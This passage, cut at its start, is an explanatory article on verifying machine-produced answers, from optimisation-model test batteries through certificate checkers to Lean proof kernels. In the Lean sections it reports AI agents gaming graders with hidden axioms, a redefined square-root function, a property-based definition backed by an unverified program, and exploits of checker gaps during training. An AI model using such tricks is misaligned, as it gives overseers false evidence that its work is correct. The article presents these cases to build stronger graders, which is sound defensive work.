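| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The battery flagged none of the correct formulations, as the theorem predicts, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. The threshold test flagged more than half of them. It caught more of most kinds of error than the battery did, but it flagged doubled objectives and redundant constraints at exactly the same rate as correct formulations, so those flags are not evidence that it detected the errors.

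With the human-written formulation available, the battery detected 56.1% of errors of the five core kinds (the rows from "Minimise and maximise confused" to "Term missing from the objective"). For some errors, Li and Hai could prove that a test would apply only under certain conditions. On five such kinds, the battery detected 70.0% of the errors where it had confirmed the condition and 23.5% of the others. It caught all 270 missing constraints for which it had confirmed that no plan should exist at the extreme value.

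The battery can also find errors that an answer key would miss. Among the kinds of error it can detect in principle, it caught 40.4% of the 1,321 faulty formulations that had the same best value as the correct one. For example, a formulation might contain the number 300 where it should read the budget from the data. It gives the right answer with the original data, but it still gives 40 kg when the tester sets the budget to zero. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Li and Hai compared the human-written formulations for 207 NL4OPT problems with the published answers and found 18 answers that did not follow from the formulation.

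These detection rates are too optimistic for the battery's intended users, who have no human-written formulation. Without one, detection across all the planted errors fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and the table implies a rate of about 29% for the five core kinds. Detection of missing constraints fell to zero, because the battery's expected results then come from the faulty formulation, which lacks the constraint. Li and Hai's software partly closes this gap by rejecting formulations that leave out a number given in the text before testing begins.

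A failure is therefore more trustworthy than a pass. If 30% of formulations are faulty and the battery catches 29.2% of them, every formulation it flags is faulty, so the user can act on a failure at once. But 23% of the formulations that pass are also faulty, which is only slightly better than the 30% expected without testing.

### When the roles are wrong

The guarantee also depends on knowing each number's role. In the experiment with planted errors, the roles came from human annotations. In practice, a language model has to identify them from the text, and a wrong role can make a correct formulation fail. If the model labels the truck's load of 10 crates a requirement, the formulation passes the direction test only if a larger load makes the best plan worse or leaves it unchanged. Raising the load to 20 crates cuts emissions from 40 kg to 24 kg, so the correct formulation fails.

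Li and Hai had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, extract the roles and write formulations for NL4OPT problems. The battery flagged 155 of the 562 formulations that gave the right answer. A language model and human auditors then compared the flagged formulations with the problem text.

| What the review found | Formulations |
|---|---|
| The failed test had identified a real fault | 5 |
| The roles were wrong, but the formulation was also faulty | 31 |
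| The roles were wrong and the formulation was correct | 119 |

So 76.8% of these flags were false alarms in the ordinary sense. They don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a flagged formulation is inconsistent with the roles it was tested against. A user who wants to know whether the formulation matches the text has to check the roles too.

Li and Hai's remedy is to skip a test if the formulation uses the number in a way that contradicts the role the software gave it. For example, if the software has labelled the truck's load a requirement but the formulation uses it as a rate, the direction test doesn't run. This reduced the flags on formulations with the right answer from 155 to 13. The share of wrong formulations that the battery caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%, because the rule also skips tests when the label is right and the formulation misuses the number.

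The results with a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, followed a similar pattern. On MAMO ComplexLP, a set of harder problems, the battery flagged 17 of the model's formulations, and all 17 had wrong answers. But the model's first attempts solved only 21.1% of those problems, so the battery did not flag most of its failures.

### What a false alarm costs

Whether the battery's few false alarms make up for the errors it misses depends on what happens after a flag. Li and Hai compared the costs for a user who reviews every flag. On Qwen's formulations for four sets of problems, the threshold test raised 3,508 flags to the battery's 1,094, with more than four times as many false alarms. The threshold test is still cheaper if a missed error costs at least 1.75 times as much as a review, and most businesses would probably lose far more than that by acting on a faulty formulation. The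 calculation leaves out one advantage of the battery. A failed test shows which number is involved, which makes the fault easier to find.

False alarms do more damage when software acts on them automatically. Li and Hai had Qwen write eight formulations for each problem in MAMO EasyLP, an easier set, and took the most common answer, which was right for 43.6% of the problems. When they first discarded the formulations that the threshold test flagged, the figure fell to 29.8%, because the test had removed many correct ones. Filtering with the battery instead gave 42.4%, slightly worse than not filtering.

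A language model acting as a judge detected more errors than the battery. Li and Hai tested both on 132 planted errors and 60 correct formulations. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash with a majority vote over five verdicts, caught 93.2% of the errors and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct formulations. The battery caught 47.7% and wrongly flagged none. Excluding doubled objectives and redundant constraints left 108 errors, of which both methods caught 62, the judge alone caught 43, and the battery alone caught one. Adding the battery to the judge therefore caught only one more of these errors, but the battery's 63 flags came with a proof, while a person still had to check the others. Li and Hai suggest using the battery first and treating the judge's objections as advice.

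## Which checks give guarantees without a full proof of the answer?

Li and Hai's battery can prove that a formulation is wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is right. For some tasks, a verifier can give a reliable PASS without solving the task again or receiving a full formal proof. The verifier either makes random choices that the solver can't predict or requires the solver to supply evidence that is easy to check.

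### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Suppose a solver multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Repeating the multiplication by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a faster test. The verifier picks a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, then computes A(Br) and compares it with Cr. This takes about 3n² steps, because it requires only three matrix-vector multiplications.

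If C is correct, A(Br) equals Cr for every r, so the test never rejects a correct answer. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. For any choice of the other entries of r, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

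For example, let A have the rows (1,2) and (3,4), and let B have the rows (1,0) and (1,1). The product AB has the rows (3,2) and (7,4), but suppose the solver returns (3,2) and (7,5). Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | PASS |
| (1,0) | (3,7) | (3,7) | PASS |
| (0,1) | (2,4) | (2,5) | FAIL |
| (1,1) | (5,11) | (5,12) | FAIL |

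The verifier can repeat the test with new vectors and accept C only if it passes every time. After 20 independent trials, a wrong answer has at most one chance in 1,048,576 of passing. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 trials take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

The 4.9% limit after 60 rejections of known-bad inputs applied only to candidates drawn the same way as those inputs. But Freivalds' bound holds for each wrong matrix separately, even one chosen by an adversary who has read the verifier's code, because it depends on the verifier's own random choices. Retrying still helps such an adversary, but a developer can calculate how much. With 20 trials per attempt, a million wrong attempts have at most a 61% chance of producing a false acceptance. With 40 trials, that limit falls to about one in a million.

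The guarantee requires that the solver cannot predict the vectors. If the verifier uses the same 20 vectors every time and the matrices have more than 20 columns, a solver that learns the vectors can construct a wrong answer that always passes. Developers often fix a program's random seed to make its verdicts repeatable, but doing so here would remove the guarantee. The verifier can instead draw new vectors after each submission and store them so that the check can be replayed.

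The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds its results, A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even for a correct product. The verifier then needs a tolerance, which can let small errors pass. The bound also holds only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. Code that mistakenly chose the zero vector every time would accept every matrix. Testers still need known-bad inputs to find such bugs, though a single wrong matrix would be enough to expose this one.

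### Program checking

Freivalds' test is an example of program checking, a method that Blum and Kannan developed for programs that nobody has proved correct (*Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, 1989). Their checker judges a program's output on one input at a time, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. With high probability, it must accept if the program is correct on every input and reject if the output being checked is wrong. If that output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) explains that researchers designed these checkers for specific functions, using the mathematical properties of each.

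Sorting has a checker of this kind. The repaired sorting verifier, which compared the lengths and totals of the lists, accepted [2,2,2] for the input [3,1,2]. A checker can instead pick a random number z, subtract each entry of a list from it, multiply the differences, and compare the products for the input and output. Rearranging a list doesn't change its product. Here the input gives (z − 3)(z − 1)(z − 2) and the output gives (z − 2)³. These differ by 2 − z, so they are equal only when z is 2. If the checker draws z from a million whole numbers, the wrong list has at most one chance in a million of passing this comparison. If two lists of n numbers are not rearrangements of each other, their products agree for at most n − 1 values of z.

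Some checkers test a program's answer by running the program on related random inputs, without solving the original problem themselves. Two graphs, or networks of points and links, are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose a program claims that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, randomly shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled graph and G. If the claim is true, a correct program will report a match exactly when the coin chose G. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from G or H, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. A false claim therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

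### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can use to confirm that the answer is correct. Checking the certificate should be simpler than solving the problem, since otherwise the checker could just solve the problem again. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed such algorithms in 2011.

For example, a solver might be asked whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its points can be split into two groups so that every link joins one group to the other. If the solver answers yes, its certificate is the split, and the checker confirms that each link joins the two groups. If it answers no, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed route with an odd number of links. In the route A–B–C–D–E–A, if A is in the first group, B must be in the second, C in the first, D in the second and E in the first.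 But E is also linked to A, and both are in the first group, so no split is possible, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

The checker only has to confirm that the five links exist, that they form a closed route, and that five is odd, regardless of how the solver found the route. A bipartite graph has no odd cycle, so a faulty solver that reports that a bipartite graph is not bipartite cannot produce a valid certificate. A solver might also produce an invalid certificate for a correct answer. The checker would then reject that answer, and the developer would lose a usable result but would not accept a false one.

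### Certificates that a formula has no solution

SAT solvers decide whether any choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions called clauses. If a solution exists, the solver can return it for anyone to check, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect unless it comes with a certificate. Many safety claims rely on an "unsatisfiable" answer, because an engineer can try to show that an attack is impossible by asking a solver whether any values would make it work.

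LRAT, a certificate format for such answers, records a chain of small deductions. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two more clauses. Each comes with a hint, which lists the clauses the checker needs, in order.

| Step | New clause | Hint | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
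| 5 | x | 1, 2 | If x were false, clause 1 would make y true and clause 2 would fail |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails |

No values can satisfy an empty clause, so the original four clauses have no solution. In the older DRAT format, the checker must search for the clauses that justify each step. LRAT's hints name those clauses, which removes the search and makes an LRAT checker small enough to verify formally.

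Even a small checker can be wrong. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used unverified checker, accepted an empty clause with no hints, and so passed a "proof" that a satisfiable formula had no solution. Another checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks a base-eight number in some programming languages. This made two unrelated clauses look contradictory. A certificate removes the need to trust the solver only if the checker is correct and interprets the problem as its user does.

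### Verified checkers written by AI agents

Philipp had AI agents write checkers for several kinds of certificate, along with proofs that the checkers are sound. Nearly all the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. For LRAT, the agents wrote a reference checker in Isabelle, a proof assistant, and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. The theorem for the fast checker is

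accepted ⟹ parse(b) = f for some formula f, and f is unsatisfiable,

where b is the input file as a string of bytes. This covers every possible certificate, including any that an adversary designs to fool the checker. It also covers the parser, the code that turns the file into a formula, relative to a reviewed definition of the file format.

The theorem does not specify when the checker must accept, so a checker that rejected some valid certificates would still satisfy it. Testers therefore need known-good inputs even after the proof. Philipp's LRAT checkers accepted all 206 genuine certificates in one collection, the largest 4.6 gigabytes. In a separate comparison, neither checker accepted any of about 3,200 certificates that it should have rejected.

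The theorem also did not originally connect the checking code's result to the verdict the program printed. The program called one function to print "verified" and exit, and another to report a rejection. Mutation testing showed that the program still passed verification with these calls swapped. The checking code was still correct, but the altered program printed "verified" on every rejection. Running the complete program on one known-bad certificate would have exposed the swap.

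The agents fixed this by adding a condition to the function that prints "verified". Verus now accepts a call to it only where the program has established that the formula is unsatisfiable. Before the fix, all six hand-written mutants of the verdict-printing code passed verification. Afterwards, Verus rejected all 23 mutants of that code in the three Rust checkers, including those six.

The code inside the printing functions has to be trusted, because Verus doesn't verify what they write to the screen or which exit code they set. A change there could produce a false verdict. Philipp's remedy is to freeze the files that contain them and have a separate tool reject any change. For the LRAT checker, this input and output code is 434 lines long. A user also has to trust the specification, the Rust compiler, and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic, in which Philipp knows of three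 bugs that allow false proofs. The reference checker does not depend on Verus or the Rust compiler, so a user who runs both checkers is less exposed to those bugs.

Verus relies on a solver, z3, to prove that programs meet their specifications. The agents modified z3 to produce certificates and used them to check its 3,726 answers for all three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. Every certificate passed. These checks matter because z3 makes mistakes. Philipp found cases in which it reported that a satisfiable formula had no solution, although Verus does not produce formulas of those kinds.

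The agents' own tests were not enough for the unverified parts. One trusted parser, for formulas about fixed-width numbers and floating-point arithmetic, had no second version to compare it with. An independent review made 18 targeted changes to this parser, and 15 of them passed the agents' tests. Three of those 15, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", could have led to false acceptances. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 changes.

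A verified checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver, ignored commands that cancel earlier assumptions. When the only contradiction involved a cancelled assumption, it answered "unsatisfiable" and produced a valid proof for its misread version of the problem. Philipp's LRAT checker accepted the proof because the formula it received was unsatisfiable. To prevent this, the checkers that Philipp built for z3's certificates read the original problem directly and reject any cancelled assumption.

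### A proof checker inside the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The eBPF verifier first checks that each program is safe, but it rejects some safe programs because its analysis is imprecise. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes u bytes, the second starts at byte u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. But the eBPF verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately, each as a number between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

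An extension called BCF lets a solver outside the kernel supply the missing argument. The kernel writes a formula stating that the program reaches the second write and that the write goes past the end of the buffer. The solver returns a certificate that this formula is unsatisfiable, which here has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. A checker inside the kernel then examines the certificate. If the checker accepts an invalid certificate, an unsafe program could run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the system.

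BCF's checker has no correctness proof, so Cai and colleagues built a verified replacement, Keel, using AI tools to help write the code and proofs. They proved three properties in Lean, another proof assistant.

- Keel accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable.
- Its C code never performs an operation whose result the C language leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it allocates.
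- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input, so a small malicious certificate can't stall the kernel.

These properties hold for every certificate, provided that the eBPF verifier writes the right formula, the C compiler works correctly, and the kernel's own functions behave as specified. Cai and colleagues must also trust a 268-line program that prints the verified code as C, and their own definitions of fixed-width arithmetic and the C operations they use. The proofs connecting Keel's 6,616 lines of C to its specification and resource limits take about 65,000 lines.

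While writing the specification, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker. One rule for comparing products was correct for ordinary integers but not for the kernel's fixed-width numbers. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 is too large to represent and wraps around to −128, so the rule could "prove" a false statement. They discovered this when they could not prove the rule sound. The checker also accepted some steps without checking them, and these made up 7.2% of the steps in the certificates from BCF's own evaluation. A kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged certificates that exploited such bugs, but a kernel with Keel rejected them.

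Kernels with the two checkers gave the same verdict on all 1,588 program files, most from real projects, so ordinary use would not have revealed the difference. Cai and colleagues therefore also fuzzed both checkers with about 64 million altered certificates, made by changing individual bytes, terms and steps in about 1,700 genuine ones. They then investigated any step that BCF's checker accepted and Keel rejected.

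On these inputs, Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, and the tools that watch for undefined behaviour detected none. The fuzzing tested some of what the soundness proof assumes, including the printed C code and the compiler, but did not add to the proof itself. In BCF's checker, it revealed five of the 13 bugs and rediscovered faults behind two more. Cai and colleagues found two of the five only by fuzzing. One was a rule that treated joining two strings of bits as if their order did not matter, and the other was a crash in the error-reporting code. The remaining six bugs came to light by other means, one of them by comparing BCF's code with Keel's specification. Fuzzing with 64 million known-bad and doubtful inputs was therefore no substitute for trying to prove each rule.

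### Which tasks admit short certificates

A task suits this approach if a developer can state its requirements exactly and a solver can supply evidence that is much easier to check than to find. Some tasks have short certificates for both possible answers, others for only one.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A graph is bipartite | The two groups |
| A graph is not bipartite | An odd cycle |
| Every applicant can have a different job they would accept | The list of assignments |
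| No such assignment exists | A group of applicants who would accept fewer jobs between them than there are people in the group |
| A route visits every city exactly once and returns to the start | The route |
| No such route exists | No form of evidence is known that is short for every map |

Linear optimisation has short certificates too. In the delivery example from the previous section, the best plan emits 40 kg. To show that no plan can do better, a solver can combine the delivery requirement, 10t + 10v ≥ 100, with one-fifth of the budget limit, 20t + 40v ≤ 300:

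6t + 2v = (10t + 10v) − (20t + 40v)/5 ≥ 100 − 60 = 40.

The certificate is the two multipliers, 1 and 1/5. Every linear problem with a best value has such multipliers. If the variables must be whole numbers, multipliers may not be enough to prove that a plan is optimal, and the proof can be very long. In either case, the certificate shows only that the answer is best for the formulation. A formulation with the wrong emissions figures would have an equally valid certificate.

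Claims that something does not exist are often the hardest to certify. LRAT can express a proof for any unsatisfiable formula, but the proof may be enormous. Most complexity theorists expect that no format can provide short proofs for all such formulas, though nobody has proved this. Size has also been a practical obstacle. Cai and colleagues report that ExoBPF, an earlier project to attach proofs to kernel programs, was abandoned after the proofs turned out to be very large.

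A failing input is a short proof that a program is faulty, but there is usually no equally short proof that a program is correct. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) uses the easier kind of proof, accepting a reported security flaw only when a program confirms a working demonstration of it.

Many tasks given to AI agents have no exact requirement to certify. No short calculation can establish that a summary is fair or a reply to a customer is tactful. Other tasks have exact requirements but depend on facts outside the answer. To confirm that an agent cancelled a booking, the verifier needs a record from the booking system, and its verdict is only as reliable as that record.

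## What does a proof kernel guarantee, and what does that rest on?

A certificate checker handles one kind of claim, such as that a formula has no solution. A proof kernel can check a proof of any statement that its logic can express, including that a program works on every possible input. The proof assistant Lean has such a kernel. Cai and colleagues used Lean for Keel, and many developers of AI systems for mathematics use it too. A proof that Lean accepts is much stronger evidence than a pass on known-bad inputs, but that evidence depends on more than the kernel.

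### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, called a proof term. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

1. A person or a model writes the statement and a proof, usually with tactics. A tactic is a small program that tries to build part of the proof, for instance by simplifying an equation.
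2. Lean runs the tactics and fills in details that the author left out. This step, called elaboration, produces a complete proof term.
3. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement.

The proof term for "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof *h* of "A and B" and returns the pair (h₂, h₁), where h₁ is the first part of *h* and h₂ is the second. The kernel checks the term by applying one rule to each piece. Since h₂ proves B and h₁ proves A, the pair proves "B and A", so the function proves the whole statement. If a model wrote a function that returned (h₁, h₂) instead, the kernel would reject it, because by the same rules that function proves "if A and B, then A and B", which doesn't match the statement.

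A tactic can be badly written or call a language model without putting the result at risk, because the kernel still checks the term the tactic produces. According to ammkrn's *What is the kernel?*, the kernel contains only the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

The kernel also allows axioms, statements it accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs use up to three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof group related objects and treat the members of a group as equal. An author can declare more axioms, and a theorem that uses them is only as reliable as they are.

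### One kernel for every theorem

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program, the kernel, can check the proofs it produces. Users then have to trust the kernel but not whatever found the proof. Hickey relied on this when directing a group of AI agents that proved mathematical theorems, verified a compiler and designed a processor over five weeks (*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, 2026). Hickey reviewed the statements, but nobody reviewed the proofs. The kernel covered only part of the hardware. In the first version submitted for manufacture, 288 of the chip's 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs checked in Lean.

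Developers have to check each machine-written verifier separately, because confidence in one gives them little reason to trust the next. In the earlier calculation, 432 of 10,000 verifiers were still faulty after testing. If one kernel judges all 10,000 tasks, developers can concentrate on checking a single program, and each bug they fix is fixed for every task. But a bug they have not found puts all 10,000 verdicts at risk.

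*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean's proof kernel instead of a separate verifier for each problem. It asks models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. An earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a specially written verifier for each problem. Its developers removed two problems in July 2026 because the verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Those verifiers also check only concrete objects, such as graphs, so a problem cannot be solved if no suitable object exists. The developers estimate that 10–40% of their problems are unsolvable for this reason. In Lean, a model can instead prove that the conjecture is false.

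The kernel's FAIL is less informative than its PASS. A model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, sometimes because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, lacks a standard result the argument needs. A rejected proof therefore doesn't show that the conjecture is false, or even that the model's reasoning was wrong.

### A proof about sorting

For the sorting example, the statement to prove is that, for every list *l*,

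sort(l) is in ascending order, and sort(l) is a rearrangement of l.

Suppose the program sorts a list by setting aside the first number, sorting the rest, and inserting the first number where it belongs. The proof has two parts. The first covers the empty list, which the program correctly returns empty. The second covers any longer list and assumes that the program sorts the shorter remainder correctly. Inserting the first number in its proper place keeps the list in order and adds only that number, so the longer list is sorted correctly too. The kernel checks these two parts once, and together they cover lists of every length.

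No such proof exists for the earlier program that stores three answers and returns the empty list for every other input. Given [5,4], it returns the empty list, which is not a rearrangement of [5,4], so the statement is false. If the kernel and its logic are sound, the kernel will never accept a proof of that statement, no matter how many times a solver tries. The statement has to include both conditions, though, because the kernel checks only what the statement requires.

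### Why a successful compile is not enough

Lean's editor shows double check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted a proof of it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the marks are enough for everyday work by honest authors, whose mistakes are accidental. But the guide treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and those programs can interfere with the check.

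A file can also compile with part of the proof missing. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof and records the gap as an axiom. A theorem that depends on an unfinished one still gets the check marks, so a user has to list the theorem's axioms to find the gap. The list also shows any axioms the author added. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman et al., 2026) describes submissions from two coding agents that compiled only because of workarounds. One submission added an axiom without containing the word "axiom", so a text search for the word would have missed it.

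A program that runs during compilation can also add a theorem to the environment, Lean's record of established definitions and results, without sending it to the kernel. Later proofs can use that theorem as if the kernel had checked it.

Some submissions prove a different statement from the one requested. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines its own "square root" function, which returns its input unchanged, and then proves that the square root of 4 is 4. The proof is valid for the new function, but the theorem appears to be about the ordinary square root.

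Lean can prove some statements by computing the answer. The kernel can do the computation itself, but this is slow. With native evaluation, Lean instead compiles the computation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result through an axiom. The trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be reliable, then also includes Lean's compiler and any faster code that a library substitutes for its own definitions.

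*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) shows how much computation a proof can take without native evaluation. A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of every prime that divides it, as 8 and 9 are. Mian and Siddique proved that no three consecutive numbers below 10¹⁴ are all powerful, and the kernel did all the arithmetic. A single check up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but one up to 10⁹ used too much memory to finish, so they split the full range into 3,204 pieces, which took about 30 hours of processor time. An ordinary program had searched up to 10²², 100 million times as far, by 2011, but relying on that result means trusting unpublished code.

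### Checking the proof again from a clean start

The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks as the risk of deception rises. All of these checks rely on the formal statement meaning what the user intended.

| Check | What it adds | What else the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The kernel, and that imported files are honest and use no false axioms |
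| List of axioms | Finds gaps and added axioms in everything the theorem uses | The kernel, and that imported files are honest |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | The kernel, that the stored files are well formed, and that no imported code changed the statement's meaning |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy | The kernel, Comparator itself and the isolation |

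lean4checker catches theorems that skipped the kernel the first time, because it starts afresh and replays every declaration. It does not check whether the file proves the theorem that the user asked for. SafeVerify, a tool adapted from it, also requires the submission to contain the target theorem, with an identical statement and identical definitions, and to use only the three standard axioms.

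*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used SafeVerify to grade AI agents' attempts at 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with no network access. A second container compiled the agent's proof with a clean copy of Lean, and a third ran SafeVerify. Only the text of the proof left the agent's container, so an agent that tampered with its own copy of Lean could not affect the grading. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures.

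Adamczewski then checked the same submissions with Comparator, a newer tool from Lean's developers. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The score fell to 144, so the choice of checker made little difference here, but deliberate attacks are a harder test. In January, Lean users discussed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had passed SafeVerify (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). SafeVerify's developer agreed that Comparator's approach was safer.

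FrontierMath Erdős checks submissions with Comparator. Comparator compiles each submission in a sandbox to limit what its code can change, and it reaches its verdict outside the sandbox. It accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition the statement depends on match the trusted copy, the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and the kernel accepts a full replay of the proof. Under these rules, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the benchmark and the other four models solved none of it.

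These rules give less protection when a task leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. The description of Comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, gives an example in which the solver is meant to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by defining a statement S and proving that S is equivalent to the hypothesis. The solver can define S as the hypothesis itself, and the proof is then valid but doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

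FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by asking for a proof of a fixed conjecture or of its negation. One of its problems is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned the problem into three conjectures, one for each number.

### A faster check with a known gap

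Replaying a proof takes time, which matters when a model in training produces thousands of proofs at each step. AXLE, a cloud service for Lean, skips the replay. Its verification tool rejects proofs that have gaps, add axioms or change the statement, but it assumes that every declaration in the environment went through the kernel. Xin and colleagues compared the tool with two stricter ones on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users.

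| Checker | Median time per request | Requests with a verdict within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 93.8% |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both gave a verdict, with 58 acceptances and 880 rejections. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that AXLE accepted, because the internal names of private definitions differed and SafeVerify incorrectly treated this as missing material. If the 880 rejections were independent, AXLE would accept at most about 0.3% of the submissions that Comparator rejects.

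That limit applies only to requests like these, from users who are not trying to cheat. Xin and colleagues give an example of a file that AXLE accepts but a replay would reject, in which a program adds a false statement without having the kernel check it. They have not seen this in real requests, and they advise anyone who checks adversarial submissions to add a stricter tool. But they also list reinforcement learning among AXLE's main uses, and a model in training may learn to do whatever earns a reward. This gap would be especially damaging because every statement follows from a false one, so a model that learned the trick could use it to "prove" any theorem.

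A developer could close the gap by running Comparator only on the proofs that AXLE accepts. In the comparison, this would have been about 6% of the requests, so most of the speed advantage would remain. That advantage would shrink as the model improved and more of its proofs passed.

### A valid proof about the wrong program

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 software projects converted into Lean, with 2,705 specifications written for them. In the main version, an agent has to write the missing functions and prove that they meet every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects.

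The grader first copies the parts the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh copy of the project, which undoes any change to the specifications. It then compiles the project and lists the axioms each proof depends on. Finally, it uses fixed rules and a language-model judge to look for definitions that make proofs trivial.

The axiom check rejected 368 results, most often because the agent had used native evaluation. For example, in a project that converts data to text, GPT-5.5 used native evaluation to prove that each of 58 characters converts back to the number it stands for. The claim is true and the method is a legitimate part of Lean, so the rejection is correct only because Ye and colleagues want proofs that the kernel has checked in full.

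The third layer exists because a proof can pass the other two without covering the program that runs. One task called for a function that finds the cost of the cheapest route through a network. Lean lets an author define a value by its properties without saying how to compute it. An agent defined the function's output as the cost of the cheapest route, which made the proof of correctness almost automatic. Such a definition cannot run, so the agent told Lean to execute an ordinary route-finding program instead, which the proof did not cover.

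That program gave the same output as the reference on all 20,440 networks that Ye and colleagues generated, so it was probably correct. But the proof was only about the definition, so it would have been just as valid if the program had been wrong. A stronger specification would not have helped, because the agent's definition satisfies any specification that picks out a single best answer. The grader now rejects every submission that substitutes a program in this way. Even without a substitution, a proof about a Lean function applies to the compiled program only if the compiler is correct.

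### Bugs in the kernel

All these grading systems rely on the kernel, and kernels have bugs. A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found one in the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version of Lean, during its entire release history. People periodically found new ones in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, and Carneiro attributes this to the many interacting features in its kernel. Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that users have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

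Developers fixed two soundness bugs in Lean 4, the current version, within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the bug did not affect proofs checked with it.

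The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement on 28 July and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which draws on an article by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* attribute the bug to a type check that the kernel skipped for certain nested definitions. The exploit worked even through Comparator.

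Another fault, disclosed in September, was outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). An error in a low-level function for cutting up text let Lean show its check marks beside a meaningless proof. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the fix first appeared in a test release of 4.34.0.

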